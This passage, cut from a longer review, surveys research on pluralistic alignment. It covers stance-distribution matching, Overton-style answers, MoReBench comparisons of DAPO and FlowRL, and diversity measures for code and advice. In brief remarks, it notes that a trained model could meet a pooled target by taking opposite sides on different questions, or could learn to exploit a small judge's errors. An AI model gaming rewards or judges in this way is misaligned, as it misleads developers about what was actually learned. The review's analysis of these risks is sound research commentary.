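|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 12% | 41% |
| 50 | 0.004% | 40% |

The second penalty changes only the shares of the views. Within each view, the probabilities stay the same as under ordinary steering, so at a high λ the model may repeat one answer for each side in roughly the right proportions. The less rewarded view can still become very rare if the reward gap is large compared with w.

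One language model judges which prompts involve the chosen value, and another rates each answer on the seven-point scale. Estimating the shares for every prompt separately would need too many samples, so the program pools the ratings over all relevant prompts. The model that writes the answers could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest.

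Dierking and colleagues ran two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each rewarding one value and setting a target for another. In the first, the probability of default answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on the other value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second result was weaker, probably because many questions involved both values, so the reward and the target pulled the same answers in different directions.

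The model moved closer to both targets without reaching them. Each training step required a judge to rate up to 64 answers, and the final shares are only as accurate as those ratings. The tests didn't measure whether the trained models remained steerable.

### Who decides which views appear

Stance-distribution matching leaves the developer to decide what share of responses should take each stance. Copying the shares from a reference population doesn't settle the matter, because a question that splits people 55/45 in one country may split them 20/80 in another. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general-purpose model should match. For many open-ended questions, nobody has collected data on how opinions are divided.

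Other methods leave this choice implicit. Ordinary reward training favours broadly acceptable answers, majority labels favour whatever wins most head-to-head votes, max-min training favours the worst-off group, and calibrated rewards reflect the mix of raters the developer happened to recruit. Stating the target at least lets other people see the choice and dispute it.

An Overton-style answer presents several views together, which avoids having to fix each view's share. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers. Somebody still has to decide which views to include. If they include poorly supported views too readily, the answer creates a false balance between those views and well-supported ones. Sorensen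 and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has, but note that language models have trouble doing this.

The two remedies can also work against each other. In both tests of stance-distribution matching, the target gave neutral or balanced answers a weight of zero, so training rewarded the model for taking sides, which an Overton-pluralistic model should often avoid.

Steerability again raises the question of which perspectives to allow, because a model that adopts any perspective on request would also adopt hateful ones. Sorensen and colleagues therefore favour steering within an acceptable range. They also warn that steering by broad labels, such as a nationality or a religion, can produce stereotypes.

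Facts need different treatment from values. If 30% of a population believes a false medical claim, a model that matches the population's distribution of opinions repeats the claim 30% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which evidence can establish or nearly everyone accepts, from reasonable ones. But their definition also counts an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it, so a popular falsehood could count as reasonable unless the developer adds a restriction. It is therefore safer to decide whether a question has a correct answer before counting opinions.

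Safety is harder to exempt, because people disagree about what is harmful. In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did. A safety standard would depend on who the raters were if it used average ratings, and would leave out most of the people it affects if experts set it. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, safer than reproducing the raters' disagreement. They add that frequent refusals make a model less useful and that the framing of an apparently neutral answer can still favour one side.

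## Moral reasoning, where maximising reward did no worse

Steering costs little if the answers it removes were bad, or said nothing that the remaining answers leave out. Moral dilemmas seem an unlikely place to find this, since people disagree about them. *MoReBench*, a benchmark of such dilemmas, starts from the premise that they allow several defensible conclusions. Yet when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare training methods in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, the best scores came from a method that simply maximises reward. (This is not the team behind Verbalized Sampling.)

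### Five training methods on moral dilemmas

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria. According to Scale Labs, these cover what experts think an answer should include or avoid, such as identifying the moral considerations, weighing trade-offs and giving a practical recommendation. One part, Public, contains everyday dilemmas. The other, Theory, asks for reasoning within a named framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. Zhang and colleagues turned the criteria into a reward between −1 and 1:

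reward = (weight of good criteria met / total good weight) − (weight of bad criteria met / total bad weight)

OpenAI's GPT-5 normally checks the criteria, but using it throughout training would have cost too much. The researchers therefore trained a small judge, based on Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate its verdicts. The judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on Public and 69% on Theory.

They then trained two language models with five methods. Four of these, PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO, maximise the average reward. The fifth, FlowRL, is a distribution-matching method designed to give each answer a probability proportional to exp(λ × reward), which is the reward-tilted distribution without the base model's probabilities. The table shows the average score over eight answers.

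| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, Public | Llama-3.1-8B, Public | Qwen2.5-7B, Theory | Llama-3.1-8B, Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DAPO came first in every column, but it was the only maximiser that consistently beat FlowRL. PPO and GRPO scored below FlowRL in every column, while REINFORCE++ beat it in one, tied in one and lost in two. DAPO and GRPO both maximise reward, yet the gap between them is larger in every column than the gap between DAPO and FlowRL, so the details of training mattered more here than the choice between maximising and matching. One of DAPO's changes to GRPO helps preserve unlikely answers by raising the limit on how fast an improbable token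 can gain probability.

The average score is also a poor test of what FlowRL is for. Getting as close as possible to its target means maximising

average reward + (1/λ) · entropy of the answers

so FlowRL deliberately gives up some reward for a wider spread. Suppose the best answer for one side of a dilemma scores 0.70 and the best answer for the other side scores 0.65. A perfect maximiser always gives the first and averages 0.70. At λ = 10, perfect matching gives the second 38% of the time and averages 0.68. The maximiser wins on score, but one side of the dilemma has disappeared from its answers.

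### Why the high-scoring answers look alike

Zhang and colleagues instead attribute DAPO's success to good moral answers lying closer together than good solutions in mathematics. They embedded 500 high-reward answers to each question and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. In the six examples they show, the mathematics solutions form several separate clusters, while the moral answers gather in one. If only one region has a high reward, a method that concentrates on it doesn't miss good answers elsewhere.

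The plots are weak evidence for this. They include no numerical measure of spread, and the plotting method, t-SNE, keeps neighbours together but can distort larger distances. The embeddings may also fail to capture the conclusions, since they distinguish poorly between opposing statements. By default, the embedding network processes only about the first 256 word pieces of a text, so it may miss a decision that comes at the end.

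One dilemma that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail supports their conclusion better. A fashion blogger has received a poor-quality dress from a brand that offers career opportunities in exchange for a positive review. The researchers compared two answers from each of three models, trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six answers set out the arguments for both options, then recommended writing an honest but constructive review and talking to the brand privately. FlowRL is meant to produce a wider spread of answers, but this made no visible difference here.

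The rubric could be responsible for this. It rewards listing considerations, weighing them and recommending something practical, and all six answers follow that template. A rubric can also favour one conclusion over another. The formula scales good and bad criteria separately, so when a rubric has only one bad criterion, any answer that meets it loses a full point, which is as much as an answer can gain by meeting every good criterion. That penalty would be reasonable if the criterion were "advises misleading readers", but a criterion against leaving one's ageing parents would make one side of the earlier question about a job abroad count as wrong.

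Zhang and colleagues did not count how many different conclusions remained after training. Average scores do not measure this, because eight identical answers can have the same average as eight different ones. Labelling the recommendation in each answer, before and after training, would have tested the claim directly.

The scores may also overstate the improvement in moral reasoning. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, apparently a later version of the study, describes a pipeline that uses the small judge for both training and evaluation. A model that learned to exploit the judge's errors would therefore score well in the evaluation too. This is especially concerning for Theory, where the judge often disagreed with GPT-5. Longer answers may also meet more criteria, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the separate length-corrected score that Scale Labs offers.

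The later version concludes more narrowly that the results don't make diversity unimportant, and that researchers should test whether a particular reward calls for diversity-preserving training. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes the opposing view that when people's values differ, uniform answers are inevitably biased towards one part of the range. The narrower conclusion is compatible with this view, since a rubric score doesn't measure that bias.

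### Several views in one answer

Even if a trained model gives nearly the same answer every time, that answer may contain more than one view. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* by comparing the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They drew five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions.

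Diversity fell on the usual kind of measure: the share of word stems that two answers to the controversial questions had in common rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the average answer also grew from 37 words to 412. GPT-4 labelled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's answers presented both.

To check whether training had removed anything useful, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. On the open-ended questions, the base answers that were poorly covered were mostly unhelpful. The researchers conclude that training mainly filtered out poor content and combined the rest. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model became less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic.

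The blogger answers present both sides but don't treat them equally, because they always recommend the same course of action. A label of "both" would hide this, along with a third position that had disappeared. The finding that little of value was lost depends on how GPT-4 rates helpfulness, and its ratings may undervalue a blunt statement of an unpopular view. Lake and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that models handle diverse views well in high-stakes settings. They add that their comparison can't detect views that were already missing from the base model.

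### Diversity among good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity is useful only among outputs that are good enough to use. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched, so the comparison did not need embeddings.

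The main measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a supervised model writes 8 valid programs in 32 attempts, of which 7 are different, and after further training it writes 24, of which 12 are different. Its effective diversity rises from 22% to 38%, even though half of the valid programs are now repeats.

The experiment showed the same pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher than supervised ones on effective diversity, but their valid programs alone were about 3.1 standard deviations less diverse. For the comparison of valid programs, Shypula and colleagues measured how often two programs differed, because the share of distinct programs tends to fall as the sample grows. DPO's gain in effective diversity over supervised training was small and not statistically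 significant.

The results for stories are less clear. A language model scored quality and similarity for 100 writing prompts, and the paper's summary statistics show a large gain in effective diversity from preference training. But the published raw scores are mixed. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, diversity fell from 22.8 after supervised training to 17.9 after DPO with a plain prompt, but rose from 17.2 to 20.1 with a prompt that included worked examples.

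This measure suits someone who wants many usable programs and can discard the failures. It is less reassuring for contested questions, because producing more good answers does not help people whose view no longer appears among them. The narrowing among valid programs is the same kind of loss that Karouzos and colleagues separated from the removal of errors in Olmo 3. Moral answers also cannot be checked by running them like programs, so a quality threshold could exclude reasonable views, as it could with MARA.

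### Tasks where sameness is wanted

For some questions, variety is a fault. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide requests into eight types and define a meaningful difference for each. For example, solutions to a mathematics problem should differ in method but not in final answer, while advice should differ in perspective. They drew five answers to each of 344 prompts from five models and used language models to count the meaningfully different ones.

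At an ordinary temperature, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.11 different answers to questions with only one correct answer, so more than half of those different answers must have been wrong. It gave an average of only 1.19 different answers to requests for advice and opinions, where more variety would have helped.

The judges' verdicts on whether two answers differed were closer to people's than embedding distance was. In a study with 22 participants, the verdicts had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance.

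Jain and colleagues then told the model what kind of difference the task called for and asked for one new answer at a time. The model gave 1.06 different answers to single-answer questions and 3.20 to requests for advice, compared with 2.19 and 2.84 when it was asked only for "a different response". The average rating of GPT-4o's advice fell from 4.78 to 4.13 out of 5, although they call the loss of quality negligible.

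They also report that further training with DPO or GRPO did not necessarily reduce meaningful diversity, and sometimes increased it. This is limited evidence that preference training is harmless to diversity, because their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been post-trained. It may have lost much of its diversity earlier, as Olmo 3 did.

Treating tasks differently also requires sorting them correctly. The commercial models put 82% to 86% of prompts in the right category, but the two smaller open models did so for only 56% and 46%. If a model mistakes a contested question for a factual one, it is instructed to keep giving the same answer. Even people find moral dilemmas hard to classify. Most readers would probably accept the single answer the models gave the blogger, but no one answer would be as widely accepted for someone choosing between a job abroad and their parents.
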